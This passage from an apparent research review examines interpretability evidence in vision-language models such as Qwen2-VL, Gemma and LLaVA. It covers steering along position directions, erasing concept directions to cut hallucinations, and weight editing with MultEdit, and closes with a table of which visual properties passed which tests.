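The "up to 55%" in the paper's introduction comes from the top row, where the researchers knew the right answer when they chose the strength. The bottom row is the fairest test, though it covers only 52 errors for Qwen and 62 for Gemma, with horizontal and vertical questions combined. There, the position directions still correct about twice as many errors as random directions do.

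It is harder to say why they do. As the paper describes it, the method makes the same addition to every image token. This can't increase the difference between tokens on the left and tokens on the right, which strengthening the order would seem to require. The addition might still help through the non-linear steps that follow. It might also weaken a preference for whichever option comes first in the question, which would be enough to correct many errors under this scoring rule.

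The method had few side effects, lowering scores by at most 5 points on seven benchmarks without spatial questions. But in a transfer test on Qwen2-VL-2B, the horizontal direction corrected 33.3% of the errors on vertical questions, almost as many as the vertical direction (35.2%). Kang and colleagues had found no such transfer at the object names in LLaVA.

Whether the spillover counts against a concept depends on the variable being tested. It counts against "left", because changing left and right shouldn't affect above and below. But Cui and colleagues propose a more general variable, "first" and "second", that covers both pairs. Researchers have to specify the variable in the program before the experiment. Otherwise they could describe almost any pattern of side effects as a broader concept.

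### Erasing objects and rewriting facts

A different kind of evidence comes from methods that repair a model's behaviour. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, worked with LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. To stop a model from mentioning a dog that isn't there, they removed the direction for "dog" from the image tokens. If $t$ is the model's own activation for the word, an image token $h$ becomes

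$$h' = h - \alpha \, \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2} \, t$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They report up to 25.7% fewer hallucinations on COCO images without a loss of general performance.

Removing one direction is more specific than replacing whole tokens because it leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It shows that something aligned with the word "dog" at the image tokens affects whether the model writes "dog". But the direction comes from a word, so removing it may suppress the word without affecting the concept of a dog. If it does remove the concept, the model should also stop calling the animal a puppy or saying that there is a pet in the room.

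Erasure also has a limit that better questions can't remove. Geiger and colleagues point out that a program describing an erasure has an on-off variable for whether the concept is present, but no variable for the values it can take. Ablations can therefore indicate that a model uses a concept, but not how. Replacing the direction for "dog" with the one for "cat" and checking whether the model describes a cat in the same place would come closer to the worked test.

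After their trace pointed to the early feed-forward layers of LLaVA, Basu and colleagues developed MultEdit, which edits the weights of such a layer to change the model's answer. They report that it can correct errors and insert facts about rarely mentioned subjects. One might take this as confirmation that the early layers store the facts.

The mathematics of such edits suggests otherwise. Let $k$ be the input to a weight matrix $W$ at the words "this building", and $v$ an output that would lead to "Seattle". A standard way to install $v$ while changing the weights as little as possible is to minimise $\lVert W'k - v \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$, which gives

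$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k \rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

The edit works whether or not $W$ held anything about Seattle before, because it writes a new association into the layer, and later layers pass it on. If the edit succeeds, one can control the answer from that layer, though the unedited model may store the fact elsewhere.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this gap in text models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they compared how strongly each layer responded to causal tracing with how well an edit at that layer worked, and the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. MultEdit's success is therefore poor evidence for the trace that inspired it, and the same is true of Intermediate Representation Injection, which Li and colleagues derived from their trace.

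An edit is also little evidence about visual concepts unless its effect depends on the picture. In the early layers, the input $k$ at "this building" may be nearly the same for every photo, and the edit would then make the model answer "Seattle" for the Taj Mahal as well. A test should at least include the same question about other buildings, though even a perfect score would only show that $k$ differs between buildings.

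### Which properties have passed which parts

No visual property has passed every part of the worked test, and the evidence varies considerably between properties. Two rows of the table use results from earlier sections.

| Property and place | Models | What the intervention achieved | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right, at the object's name | 11 models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B | Predicted reversal on new photos, more often than with noise; no effect on above and below in LLaVA | Vectors of normal length; questions about colour or kind |
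| Order of objects, in the image tokens | Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 | Predicted answer with colours held constant, in drawings and composite photos | Other questions about the same patched image; a smaller subspace |
| Extent of an object, in its image tokens | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 | Predicted growth of the box | A test that separates grouping from finding similar tokens |
| Kind of object, in the image tokens | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP | Fewer mentions after erasure | Replacement by another kind; questions that avoid the erased word |
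| Colour, in the image tokens | LLaVA and several newer models | Predicted colour after swapping whole activations | A swap of colour alone; questions about shape |

The evidence that a concept is passed on is strongest for spatial position. The swaps in the image tokens used ordinary activations, changed the answer as predicted and separated colour from position. The near and far results at the object names show that later layers compare two locations and do not just pass a word along. It is reasonable to say that Qwen2-VL and Gemma use the order of objects as a variable, at least in simple scenes. For LLaVA-1.5, the same claim rests on very large vectors that reversed fewer than half of the preferences.

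The evidence is weaker for colour, although much of this research uses it as an example. Replacing the blue banana's image tokens with those of a yellow one makes LLaVA answer "yellow", but this swaps the entire banana rather than only its colour. The evidence for the original BLIP is weaker still. Its traces and the single heads found with NOTICE show where an answer can be changed, but none of those experiments swapped one property of an object while checking that the others stayed the same.
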